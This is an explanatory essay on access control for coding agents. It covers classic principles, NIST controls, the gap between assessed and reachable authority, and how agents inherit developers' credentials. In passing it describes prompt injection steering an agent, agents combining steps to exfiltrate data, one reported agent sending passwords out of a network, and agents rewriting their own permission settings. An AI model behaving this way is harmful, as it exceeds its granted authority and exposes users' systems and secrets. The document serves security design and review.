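# Access control for coding agents: whether agents exceed the permissions that security frameworks assume

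## How access control works and how coding agents act

Access control is the part of computer security that determines what each person or program may do to which files, devices and services. Its main ideas date from the 1960s and 1970s, when many users began to share one machine. A coding agent is software that uses a large language model to work on programming tasks. It reads files, runs commands and calls online services, often on a developer's own computer and under the developer's account. Coding agents choose their next command while they run, and can sometimes add tools or change their own settings. This raises a new question for access control, which is whether an agent ends up with more access than anyone meant to give it.

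### Principals, resources and permissions

The simplest way to write down an access policy is as a table. Each row belongs to a principal, meaning the person, program or service in whose name a request arrives. Each column belongs to a resource, such as a file or a database. The cells hold permissions: the specific operations that the policy lets that principal perform on that resource. A small software company might have this one:

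| Principal | Source code | Customer database | Release service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya, a developer | read, write | read | publish |
| Contractor | read, write | none | none |
| Test server | read | none | none |

Real systems seldom store the whole table. A system can keep a list of the principals who may use each resource, which amounts to storing the table by columns. Saltzer and Schroeder call this an access control list in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary. A system can instead give each principal an unforgeable ticket, which they call a capability, for each resource it may use. Whoever presents the ticket needs no further proof of permission.

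They also recommend that an empty cell mean access is denied. Users soon complain when a mistake wrongly denies them access, but a mistake that wrongly allows access may go unnoticed for years, because people doing their normal work have no reason to try actions that should be forbidden.

### The reference monitor and least privilege

A table of permissions has no effect unless some mechanism enforces it. Saltzer and Schroeder picture a wall around each protected object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. The guard is usually called the reference monitor, which Anderson (1972) described in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The study was written for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, that every access go through it, and that it be small enough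 for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson showed how a commercial system of the day failed to meet these demanding conditions. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But user programs relied on a supervisor program for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended. Treating the supervisor itself as the guard would not have met the conditions either, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to test completely.

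Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object. They were wary of designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since permissions may have changed in the meantime.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Official security controls now include their own versions of this rule. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a careful second look.

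The rule assumes someone can say what the job is. For a payroll program this is fairly easy because the job is the same every month. A coding agent gets a different job with each request, and often nobody can tell at the start which files and commands the job will need.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Ordinary computers fall well short of least privilege. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) uses the example of Solitaire, a card game that needs only a window, the user's clicks and perhaps one file for a saved game. On the widely used operating systems of the time, it ran with all of the user's permissions and could have searched the user's email without breaking any rule of the system. Phones have since narrowed this access for many apps, but a command that a developer starts from a terminal can still generally do anything the developer's account can do. This is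 called ambient authority, meaning access that a program has because of whose account it runs under, without presenting a specific grant for the action.

Miller and Shapiro used two Unix commands to show that programs don't have to work this way. Both commands copy the contents of one file into another.

- In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the copying program receives two names, which are only strings of text. To turn a name into an open file, it must be able to open any file the user might have typed. It therefore needs all of the user's access to the file system.
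- In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens the two files first and passes the open files to the program. The program could do this job with access to those two files and nothing else. (In practice it gets the user's full access anyway, because the operating system gives that to every program.)

Ambient authority causes trouble when a program acts on requests from someone with less access than the program has. The standard example is from Hardy's paper *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which calls it "a nearly true story" with inessential details changed. In the 1970s, the company Tymshare sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. Tymshare wanted statistics on how people used the programming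 language, so its staff gave the compiler a licence to write to files in SYSX, its home directory, and had it record the statistics there in a file called STAT. SYSX also contained the company's billing information, in a file called BILL.

In Hardy's account, a customer learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, which covered everything in SYSX, and opened the file. The debugging output then overwrote the billing information.

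Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any file name in SYSX, but somebody with proper access to SYSX might want output there. Checking only for BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until somebody other than its programmers gave the compiler a new permission.

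Hardy attributed the failure to the compiler having access from two sources, the customer and the licence, with no way to state which one it was using for which file. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, then found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which work like tickets. The customer gives the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a name, and the compiler holds a separate ticket for STAT. A customer who has no ticket for BILL cannot give the compiler one. "Confused deputy" is now the term for any program that a less privileged party leads into misusing access the program legitimately holds.

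### Permission and authority

A Tymshare customer could destroy the billing file without having permission to write to it. An access table would not have revealed this problem, because it would have correctly shown that the compiler had permission to write to the file and the customer did not.

Miller and Shapiro distinguish two meanings of "access": permission and authority. A program's permissions are what it may do to an object directly, while its authority includes every effect it can cause, either directly or through other programs. Suppose a tenant has no key to an apartment building's storeroom, but the caretaker fetches things from it for anyone who asks. The tenant has no permission to enter the storeroom but has the authority to get a ladder out of it. To discover this authority, one would need to know how the caretaker behaves as well as who holds which keys.

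The same holds for programs, which makes their authority much harder to determine than their permissions. A program's current permissions are recorded, but its authority depends on the behaviour of every other program it can influence. Miller and Shapiro note that one can still set an outer limit on authority by assuming that any program might pass on anything it can reach. This analysis can reliably show that a program lacks a given authority, but otherwise shows only that the program might have it. Knowing how some of the programs behave allows a tighter limit. The definitions stayed informal for a long time, and *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) was still proposing formal versions thirteen years later.

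Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege requires the least permission or the least authority, and they consider the difference enormous. The caretaker's building satisfies the principle only if privilege means permission.

### How a coding agent runs a command

Suppose Maya, from the table above, has a test that fails because of a mistake in some date-handling code. She opens a terminal in the project's folder, starts a coding agent and asks it to fix the test. Two pieces of software are involved, a model and a harness. The model takes in text and produces text, often on its maker's servers, and cannot access Maya's files directly. The harness is the program on her computer that gives the model tools, runs commands and applies permission settings. Products differ in detail, but the sequence is broadly as follows.

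The harness sends the model Maya's request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a proposed action, here a command to run the failing test, but at this stage the command is only text.

The harness then checks the proposal against its permission settings, which might allow the test command outright, forbid commands that delete files, and require the user's approval for everything else. When approval is required, the harness shows Maya a prompt with the command and waits for her to accept or refuse. If she can also choose to have her answer remembered, the harness will reuse an old decision in circumstances that may have changed, a practice Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to treat with suspicion.

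If the command passes, the harness asks the operating system to start it. The new process runs under Maya's account, and each time it opens a file, the operating system checks whether Maya may open that file. The operating system may also enforce a sandbox, which limits the files, processes and network addresses the command can reach, even if Maya's account has access to more. OpenHands, a well-known agent platform, gives its agents their own sandboxed system with a command shell and a web browser.

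Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove a requester's identity to a service. They are typically stored in files in Maya's home directory or in settings that each new process inherits from the one that started it. The command can use them unless the sandbox or the harness prevents it. A database cannot use Maya's password alone to distinguish her requests from the agent's.

When the test finishes, the harness adds the output to the text that the model receives next. The model may then propose to read the date-handling code, then to change a line, then to run the test again. The harness handles each proposal the same way until the model replies with a closing message instead of a command.

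The access table has no row for the agent, so the operating system and the database apply Maya's row to everything it does, including her permission to read customer records and publish releases. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents as programs that inherit ambient access to files, credentials and the network and then take in text from untrusted sources. It likens the harness to Hardy's compiler, with the person who installed the agent as one master and whatever document the agent last retrieved as the other. The comparison is a little loose, because Tymshare's customer had some access of his own, whereas a web page has none and can only supply instructions. When an agent follows such instructions, it is called a prompt injection. The result still resembles Hardy's case, because a party with little access steers a program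 that has a lot.

The harness usually falls short of Anderson's standard for a reference monitor. It checks the text of a command once, before the command starts, and what the command does afterwards need not pass through the harness. Hegelich and colleagues give the example of `find`, a file-searching program that looks harmless on a list of allowed commands but has an option that runs other programs. They also point to file-system links that someone can redirect between the check and the use. They conclude that enforcement has to take place where the system resolves file paths, starts processes and opens network connections. Their paper promotes their own design that works this way, but the weaknesses they list are well known and do not depend on that design. The operating system already checks access at those points, but its limits are too coarse. Without a sandbox, it applies only the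 limits of Maya's account, which are unrelated to the task of fixing a test.

### Amplification as a set difference

Before letting its developers use the agent, Maya's company might review it. Say the reviewer reads the harness settings and concludes that the agent can edit project files and run tests. Let *A*, for assessed, be the set of effects that the reviewer took the permissions to allow. Let *R*, for reachable, be the set of effects that the agent can in fact bring about, directly or through other programs. *R* is the agent's authority in Miller and Shapiro's sense. Access-control amplification is the part of *R* that lies outside *A*:

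**amplification = *R* \ *A***

If Maya's account can read the file that contains the database password, and no sandbox blocks access to the database, then reading customer records is in *R*. The reviewer never considered this action, so it is not in *A* and counts as amplification. It would no longer count if a sandbox blocked that access, which would shrink *R*, or if the reviewer found the password and accepted the risk, which would enlarge *A*.

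The phrase has no settled use for agents. It differs from "rights amplification" in Hydra, a 1970s operating system from Carnegie Mellon University. *Protection in the Hydra Operating System* (Cohen and Jefferson, 1975) explains that Hydra deliberately gave certain procedures greater rights to an object than their callers held.

Amplification also differs from a breach of least privilege, which is judged by comparing *R* with what the job needs rather than with what a reviewer foresaw. A company may knowingly give an agent full access to its servers to fix one test. That is far more access than the job needs, but none of it is amplification if the review covered all of it. Conversely, if fixing the test requires downloading a software package and the review overlooked that the agent can do so, that access is amplification but not a breach of least privilege. Amplification can exist without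 anything going wrong, because *R* includes every effect the agent can produce, whether or not it ever does.

In practice nobody can list every member of *R*, and many organisations will not have written *A* down. A single effect that the agent can produce and the review did not cover is enough to show that amplification exists. Ruling amplification out requires an upper bound on everything the agent could do, and formal results on how permissions spread restrict how far anyone can calculate such a bound in general.

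*R* can also grow after the review. Saltzer and Schroeder asked how one would find out whether a user named O'Hara could ever access a certain file. One must check whether O'Hara has access today, whether O'Hara may change the file's access list, whether O'Hara may change the rule about who changes the list, and so on up. The same problem arises with an agent that can write to its own permission settings, because a review of the settings on one day will miss whatever the agent could later write into them.

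## What security frameworks assume about whoever holds a permission

To work out which effects an agent's permissions allow (the set *A* above), a reviewer can start from a published security framework, which lists the controls an organisation should have. Some of these controls rest on assumptions that hold for an employee or a payroll program but not for a coding agent. A reviewer who shares these assumptions can follow the framework carefully and still leave effects out of *A*.

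One of the most detailed frameworks is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body. NIST updated the current edition, Revision 5, in August 2025, but FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, calls the update minor.

### How the NIST controls work

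NIST groups its controls, which are short requirements, into families. Some controls have enhancements that add to them. FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)* lists 131 controls and enhancements in its copy of the access control family, whose codes begin with AC. For example, AC-6 requires least privilege, and its seventh enhancement, AC-6(7), requires organisations to review the privileges they have assigned.

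Many controls leave details for each organisation to fill in. AC-6(7), for example, lets the organisation decide how often to review privileges and whose to review. FedRAMP fills in some of these details for cloud providers. AC-6(2) requires people with access to certain security functions to use an ordinary account for their other work, and the organisation has to name those functions. FedRAMP's *Access Control* specifies "all security functions".

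An enhancement takes effect only when someone selects it. FedRAMP selects controls for three baselines, Classes B, C and D, with the most in Class D. All three include the basic requirements for managing accounts and enforcing permissions. All three omit several enhancements that would do a lot to restrain an agent, including rules that users may not change the access policy and that applications must declare the access they need. A provider may still adopt these enhancements. FedRAMP's baselines apply to cloud services, so they are weak evidence of what a software company does on its developers' laptops, but they show that a provider can meet a demanding official baseline without these rules.

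Six assumptions about whoever holds a permission matter for agents. Some are in NIST's wording, and others come from the way organisations apply it.

| Assumption | Written in the framework, or only made in practice? | What an agent does to it |
|---|---|---|
| The account shows who decided | Partly written: a process acts "on behalf of" a user | The user sets a goal and the agent chooses the actions |
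| Behaviour is stable between reviews | Partly written: reviews are periodic, at an interval the organisation picks | The access it needs changes with each request |
| Human pace and judgement limit use | Practice, though some of the official examples describe people | It can quickly use everything its permissions cover |
| Permission for a tool predicts its effects | Practice: the controls govern access to resources | One tool can have many effects, and they can change |
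| Duties are split between accounts | Written, as AC-5 | Agents behind separate accounts may not decide independently |
| The holder cannot alter its own policy | Optional: the framework also describes the opposite policy | It may be able to write to its own settings |

### Whose decision an account records

In AC-6, NIST defines least privilege as "allowing only authorized accesses for users (or processes acting on behalf of users)" where an assigned task requires them. A process is a running program, so an assessor cannot exempt a coding agent for not being a person. The discussion that accompanies the control is looser because it limits a process's privilege to what the organisation's missions or business functions require, instead of what the assigned task requires. Publishing releases is one of the business functions of Maya's company, so on the looser reading her agent could keep the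 permission to publish while it fixes a test.

The first assumption is that a program acting "on behalf of" a user carries out actions the user chose. When a developer types a command to copy a file, she has decided which file to copy, and a log entry in her name is a fair record of that decision. When she asks an agent to fix a test, she decides only on the goal. The agent chooses the commands, but the log still lists each one under her name.

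NIST recognises a similar problem with accounts that several people share. AC-2(9) permits them only under conditions that the organisation defines, because they lack accountability. An account that Maya shares with her agent has the same weakness, although a reviewer who counts only people would see one user. NIST does not require them to share an account. Its discussion of AC-6 tells organisations to consider creating extra processes, roles and accounts where least privilege needs them, so the agent could have its own. The assumption fails mainly because developers usually start agents under their own accounts.

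### Periodic reviews and changing needs

The reviews in AC-6(7) check whether people still need the privileges they hold. NIST explains that the need may change with an organisation's mission, its technology or the threats it faces. These changes are often slow, so a review every few months can catch many of them. The access a coding agent needs, however, changes whenever the developer makes a new request.

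Suppose the agent will carry out *n* tasks before the next review, and that task *i* needs the access *N*ᵢ. A standing permission that never blocks legitimate work has to cover all the tasks together. While the agent works on task *i*, it therefore holds more than it needs:

**surplus during task *i* = (*N*₁ ∪ *N*₂ ∪ … ∪ *N*ₙ) \ *N*ᵢ**

A payroll program uses almost all the permissions it holds. The more varied a coding agent's work is, the more permissions it holds that its current task doesn't need, and even a perfect access review would not remove this excess.

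Role-based access control, AC-3(7) in the catalogue, also gives people more access than each task needs. An organisation attaches permissions to a role such as "developer", and everyone with that role inherits them, which leaves administrators far fewer assignments to manage. NIST warns that roles can also increase risk if they give people access to more information than their work requires. A developer's role covers everything developers do over a year, and an agent that runs under Maya's account has all of that access for every task.

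The catalogue offers an alternative to standing permissions in AC-2(6), dynamic privilege management, which covers systems that decide on access at run time and can change a user's privileges mid-session. NIST's examples are a user whose assignment changes and a user working at an unusual hour. Narrowing an agent's access at the start of each task would fit this description well. FedRAMP does not include AC-2(6) in any of its three baselines.

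Zero trust, described in another NIST publication, SP 800-207, takes a similar approach. An organisation stops trusting requests merely because they come from inside its own network. It grants access to each resource session by session, using current information about the requester and the device. Frequent checks help when someone uses a stolen password from an unfamiliar computer, but they help less with an agent on Maya's laptop, because each check finds the right user on the right device. The checks would also need information about the task.

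Behaviour that changes after approval is also a problem under European law. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines what the European Union's AI Act requires of companies that provide agents, and concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. This is likely to affect few coding agents. The paper lists software for ranking job applicants as high-risk, but for coding agents it lists only the Act's transparency duties and, where the code goes into a product, the Cyber Resilience Act.

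### Pace and judgement

Suppose an employee, Maya, has permission to read the customer database. The permission does not specify how many records she may read in an hour, but this seldom matters for a person because she has other work to do, reading records is slow, and she would probably ask why if someone told her to copy all of them. A reviewer who approves a broad permission for an employee relies on these limits, whether or not anyone writes them down. An agent can read every record with one command and may not ask why.

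The assumption that users work at human pace appears in the examples for NIST's access controls, but none of the controls makes it a condition of least privilege. AC-2(12) requires organisations to monitor accounts for atypical use, such as access at times or from places that do not fit "the normal usage patterns of individuals". An agent that works on Maya's laptop during her working day fits her usual times and places. Monitoring could still catch the agent if the company defined atypical use by volume, since NIST lets each organisation define the term.

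AC-23, on protection against data mining, is more useful here. NIST's suggested techniques include limiting the number and frequency of database queries and notifying staff of unusual queries. The limits work the same way whoever is asking, so an organisation can use them in place of the assumption about people. Choosing the limits is difficult, because one low enough to stop an agent from copying the customer table could also stop it from moving the table to a new server when Maya asks for that.

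### Permission for a tool and its effects

NIST writes AC-3, the control on enforcing access, in terms of subjects and objects. A subject is a user or a process acting for one, and an object is something like a file, a device or a record. The harness that runs an agent has settings about tools and commands, such as "may run the tests". That permission does not specify which objects the tests will access. A reviewer who treats the harness settings as a list of effects is making an assumption that NIST's catalogue does not support.

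One enhancement, AC-6(8), lets an organisation list software that must not run with higher privileges than the user who starts it, because that user might then gain privileges indirectly. This rule would restrict programs like Tymshare's compiler, which could write to files that Tymshare's customers could not. A coding agent on Maya's account complies because it runs with exactly her privileges. It has more privileges than its task needs, but the rule compares them only with Maya's. The rule also doesn't help against prompt injection, where the person who gains access is the author of a web page and may have no account to compare with the agent's.

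AC-3(12) comes closer to what an agent needs. It requires an application to declare, when it is installed, the system functions it needs to access. A mechanism must then enforce the declaration, and someone must approve later changes. This would work well for a program with a narrow purpose, but an agent that can run any shell command would have to declare almost everything. FedRAMP leaves this enhancement out of all its baselines.

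A policy can also lose restrictions when one component translates it for another, which lets an agent do things the user did not allow. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The written policy correctly records the summary and the recipient, but the system then issues the agent a credential that carries only a general permission to send mail. The mail service correctly accepts this credential under its own rule, and would do the same if the agent sent the summary to Bob.

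Zhou and Zhang also note that a tool can change after approval. If its maker updates it to forward data to an outside service, its name and inputs may look the same. In the terms used earlier, *R* has grown although nobody changed a permission. NIST's control on information flow, AC-4, covers data moving between connected systems and is in two of FedRAMP's three baselines. But it enforces only the flow policies an organisation has written, and someone must have foreseen the new flow to write a policy against it.

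### Separation of duties

AC-5 requires organisations to identify duties that different people should perform and to set up access accordingly. For example, NIST says that security staff who manage access controls should not also manage the audits of those controls. Maya's company might bar whoever writes a change to the payment code from approving it.

Separation of duties aims to prevent one person from causing harm "without collusion". A dishonest developer would have to persuade a colleague, who might refuse or report the attempt. This protection depends on two people deciding independently, and separate accounts are only a means to that. Suppose Maya's agent writes the change and her colleague's agent reviews it. The accounts are still separate, but if both agents use the same model and read the same project file, a malicious instruction in that file could mislead both without any collusion.

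Two agents can also combine their access, by accident or on purpose. Hegelich and colleagues describe agents that each take steps that look harmless but together move data out of a system through a shared file. NIST partly anticipates this in its discussion of AC-5, where it notes that violations of separation of duties can span several systems and tells organisations to consider those systems together.

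For especially sensitive actions, AC-3(2) requires approval from two authorised individuals, and NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. On a strict reading, an agent that approves an action on behalf of one of the two people would not meet the requirement, because an agent is not an individual. A company that lets the agent do so anyway has weakened the control.

### Who may change the policy

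NIST describes two kinds of policy that differ on whether the holder of a permission may change the rules that limit it. Under mandatory access control, AC-3(3), users with access to information may not pass it to unauthorised parties, grant their privileges to others or change the access rules. Under discretionary access control, AC-3(4), they may do one or more of these things. If an organisation uses both at once, the mandatory policy takes precedence.

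Ordinary file permissions on a developer's computer are discretionary, which means the developer can change who may read her own files, and so can any program that runs under her account. This matters for agents that can save new permission rules or add tools to their own harness, because those settings are often in files that the developer's account can edit.

Other controls could protect those settings. AC-6(10) bars ordinary users from performing privileged functions, which include disabling, circumventing or altering security controls. Whether this covers an agent's edit to its settings file depends on whether the company treats the file as a security control or a personal preference. NIST counts access control lists and the configuration of security services as security-relevant information, which favours treating the file as a control. A stricter enhancement, AC-3(5), would block access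 to such information while the system is in normal use. CM-5, a configuration management control, restricts who may change a system.

AC-25 requires a reference monitor that is "tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to be subject to analysis and testing". These are almost the same three conditions that Anderson set out in 1972. A harness that takes its rules from a file the agent can edit fails the tamperproof condition. However, AC-25 applies only if an organisation chooses it, and the organisation also decides which of its policies the monitor will enforce.

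### Guidance written for agents

NIST has already written controls that would close many of these gaps, but a company still has to choose the right ones and fill in the details they leave open for an agent. NIST began to consider how to help with this in February 2026, when it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents and asks for public comments by 2 April.

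Booth and colleagues pose questions, rather than give answers, on most of the points where an organisation would want guidance. They ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment, and whether policies can change automatically when an agent gains new tools. They ask how sensitive the result is when an agent combines data from several sources, and whether the user may see it. They also ask how an agent could prove its authority to act, how to tie its identity to the person who approves its actions, and how to keep logs that nobody can alter. They even ask how AI agents differ from other software agents.

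The proposed project covers only agents inside organisations, where there is more control over the systems they access, and leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, at least at first. Software development is one of three possible use cases. The project would draw on existing standards for identity and access tokens, and on Next Generation Access Control, which represents users, resources and policies as a single graph and can update a policy when an event occurs. Booth and colleagues consider this standard suitable for agents. If the project goes ahead, its main product will be a practice guide based on example systems that NIST builds in its laboratories. The guide would help companies that choose to follow it, but it would not add a requirement to SP 800-53.

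Guidance in the European Union was at a similar stage. Nannini and colleagues report that as of early 2026 the AI Office, which helps to enforce the AI Act, had published no guidance specifically on agents or their use of tools. The Act does not define "agent", because its drafters chose to regulate AI systems of every design. European standards bodies were drafting technical standards to support the Act, with a target of late 2026. Nannini and colleagues expect the draft on cybersecurity to address where a system should enforce limits on privilege. The drafts were confidential, so they inferred this from the Act's requirements, and the final text may differ. They themselves think the limits must be enforced outside the model.

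Security practitioners moved faster. OWASP, a non-profit group known for its lists of common software weaknesses, has published a classification of threats to agents and a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Nannini and colleagues consider this work useful for the European standards but note that it came too late for the drafts they examined. A list of threats can help a reviewer notice effects that belong in *A*. Deciding what access a particular agent should have for a particular task is a separate job, and is the subject of NIST's questions.

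### Whether agents pose a new problem

Two papers from 2026 differ on whether agents create new security problems or only repeat old ones. If agents only repeat old failures, organisations could concentrate on applying the existing controls properly. Otherwise, the controls themselves may need additions.

Hegelich and colleagues argue that many serious failures of coding agents are old operating-system and software problems that agents speed up. One of their examples is path traversal, in which a file name contains steps that lead out of the permitted folder. Another is the build hook, a script that development software runs automatically and that can stay in a project after the session that added it ends. Attackers used both long before language models existed, but an agent makes them more dangerous because it can quickly chain many ordinary programs together with the user's full access.

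They match each old problem with an old remedy. Besides complete mediation, the remedies include limits on the resources a program can use, labels that stay on sensitive data as it moves between programs, and protection against changes to a file or address after it is checked but before it is used. None of them requires the defender to predict what the model will do. Hegelich and colleagues write that "intelligence may propose actions, but it must never define its own authority."

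They also cite an incident from late 2026 in which, by their account, a defence contractor connected a personal coding agent to an unclassified Pentagon network and gave it administrative credentials. The agent ran for two months and sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. The case fits their argument well, since an administrator's credentials would have exposed the network to almost any badly behaved program. But it is a single case, and they report it second-hand.

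Zhou and Zhang contrast agents with conventional systems, in which programmers decide in advance which component calls which, and a reviewer can read the code before anyone grants access. An agent works out its plan after the user has granted access, from text that mixes instructions with whatever the agent has found. They argue that this creates three difficulties.

- The plan is often incomplete at the time of the grant. The agent may discover that it needs another file or tool only after it has looked at the first results.
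- Information can properly influence a decision without giving permission for anything. A trusted company directory may tell the agent which address belongs to Alice, whom the user has already approved. A document that asks the agent to copy Bob as well is trying to widen the grant, and it has no right to do so. Both reach the model as text.
- A grant can lapse or run out while work is still under way. Two helper agents may each have permission to buy one item when the user wanted only one in total.

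The surplus formula above treats *N*ᵢ as a fixed property of the task, but in Zhou and Zhang's argument about least privilege, an agent's *N*ᵢ depends on its plan. They imagine an assistant that has to write a report from approved records. It could process the records on the user's own system, or it could gather a larger set of data and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission requested for it, so a tool that trims unused permissions would remove nothing, even though the first plan does the same job with less disclosure.

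They express the better rule in symbols. Let Π be the set of plans that would achieve the goal well enough, *N*(π) the permissions that a plan π needs, and *G* the permissions the user has granted. The agent should look for a plan that fits inside the grant:

**find π in Π such that *N*(π) ⊆ *G***

If several plans qualify, the agent should also weigh how much each one accesses and discloses. If none qualifies, it can ask for a specific extension or propose a more modest result.

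People have always had to choose how to do a task with the access they hold. An employee tracking down a fault might copy the whole customer database to her laptop when ten records would have been enough. Employers handle such choices through training and supervision, and access tables have never captured them. With a coding agent, software makes these choices many times a day after it has been reviewed, whereas in earlier software they were usually settled before the review.

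The handling of failed requests offers a stronger case for novelty. Software that buys things online can attach the same identifier to every attempt at a purchase, so that the shop recognises a repeat and does not charge twice. Zhou and Zhang accept that this technique is well established, but it assumes that the second attempt is the same request as the first. An agent that receives no reply may change the order, split it in two or use a different tool, and the identifier then no longer matches. Zhou and Zhang support this with worked examples, so it is unclear how often it happens in practice.

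The two positions are compatible on most points because they deal with different parts of access control. Hegelich and colleagues mainly address enforcement, or whether an agent can get around a rule, while Zhou and Zhang focus more on what the rule should be and whether it still applies. Even a perfect guard needs a rule about recipients to determine whether the user wanted Bob to receive the summary, and that rule is useless if the agent can start a program that the guard does not see. Both groups also agree that checking actions one at a time is insufficient. In an experiment by Hegelich and colleagues, even an idealised policy that checked actions this way missed 4 of 12 multi-step attacks.

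Hegelich and colleagues still differ from Zhou and Zhang over an agent that picks an intrusive plan its permissions allow. If the user has allowed both local processing and the outside service, a guard will correctly let either one through. Hegelich and colleagues treat security as a property of the system's structure, so by their standard nothing has failed. For Zhou and Zhang, the agent has used more access than the task required. Both conclusions are reasonable. A reviewer can set a limit on amplification without knowing which plan the agent will choose, but needs to know the plan to judge least privilege.

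## Agents that run with a user's credentials

Much of a coding agent's access comes from credentials that were already on the developer's computer when she installed it, and that nobody decided to give it. These credentials form part of the agent's ambient authority. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists some common ones: a key for logging in to servers, a GitHub access token, a login profile for a cloud provider, and a token for publishing software packages. Ganesan classes these as bearer secrets, meaning that anyone who holds one can use it from any machine for anything it permits.

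### How an agent inherits access

Developers often keep passwords in environment variables, the named values that each new process inherits from the one that started it. Suppose Maya sets the customer database's password in her terminal and later starts her agent there. The harness and every command it runs, including the failing test, inherit the password. A harness can remove secrets before they reach a tool, but it has to do so for every tool the agent has. Microsoft (2026) found an agent whose shell commands ran without the secrets but whose file-reading tool could still reach them. Anthropic, which makes the agent, has since fixed this.

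Credentials are also stored in files, such as the key files in Maya's home directory or a settings file in the project folder. In 2025, attackers exploited this with malicious versions of Nx, a popular development tool, which collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. According to Ganesan, the malicious code searched for secrets partly by running AI command-line tools that the developers had already installed.

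An agent can sometimes use a developer's credentials without reading them. The developer signs in once to a command-line tool for GitHub or a cloud provider, and the tool stores a token. When the agent runs the tool, the tool uses that token to make the request. The model can therefore do anything the tool can do, even though the token never appears in the text the model receives.

Service connections work in a similar way. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting a model to outside tools and data. A small program called an MCP server connects the agent to a service, such as the company's issue tracker, and usually needs a credential for that service. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers by the security company Astrix, in which 88% required credentials. About 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth,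 the usual standard for letting one application act on a user's account in another. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* notes that many setup guides tell users to paste the key into a configuration file. The company, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, counted 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 were valid.

The agent can use all of this access at once. Let *C* be the set of credentials the agent can use, and *E*(*c*) the effects that a credential *c* allows. The set of effects the agent can produce, *R*, then includes at least

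***E*(*c*₁) ∪ *E*(*c*₂) ∪ … for every *c* in *C***

Giving Maya's agent its own narrow token therefore does not shrink *R* while the agent can still use Maya's credentials. Most of the remedies below depend on first putting the developer's credentials out of the agent's reach, partly by restricting its access to local files and commands.

### What the service receives and records

The customer database cannot distinguish Maya's requests from her agent's when both use her password, so none of its rules can treat them differently. Its log has the same limitation. Here is an invented extract:

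| Time | Account | Action | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:11 | maya | read | customers, 10 rows |
| 14:02:19 | maya | read | customers, all rows |

Maya typed one of these queries, and her agent ran the other while looking for the date-handling bug. The log correctly records that both requests came from her account, but nobody could tell from it which one she typed.

Other clues are weak. The network address is the same because both requests came from her laptop. The program name may differ, but the program supplies that name itself, and Maya and the agent may use the same database tool. The harness may keep a record of the commands it ran, which an investigator could match to the database's log by time. However, that record is on Maya's computer, where she or the agent may be able to change it.

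This matters most after something goes wrong, because the company might blame Maya for a query the agent ran without her seeing it, or Maya might blame the agent for a query she typed. Canceling the password to stop the agent would also lock her out. Giving the agent its own password or token would fix much of this with little effort, as long as the service records which credential each request used.

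### Credentials in published settings files

The largest body of evidence on agents and credentials concerns saved command approvals in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asks for approval before it runs most shell commands. If the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", the harness saves a rule in a settings file in the project folder. Sometimes the rule contains the exact command, so if the command includes a password, the user unintentionally stores that password in plain text.

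In November 2026 the security company Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories for copies of this file. It found 104,185, of which 1,122 (about 1.1%) held at least one real secret, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. Those copies contained 1,379 different secrets. More than a third gave direct access to a database, and another 43 were logins for public servers, some with full administrative rights. Apiiro's more widely quoted total of 2,539 also covers older versions of the file, a settings file that teams share on purpose, and saved transcripts of conversations with agents.

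Apiiro did not test whether the credentials worked, although one organisation confirmed that its key had been live. The 1.1% is a share of published files, which may not resemble those that stayed private. Apiiro also sells application security, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. But GitGuardian reached a similar conclusion with a different method. It counted everything uploaded between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, including files since removed, and found 31,088 distinct credentials, of which 5,343 worked when it detected them. These figures come from Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026), which adds that monthly leaks fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October, for reasons GitGuardian does not know.

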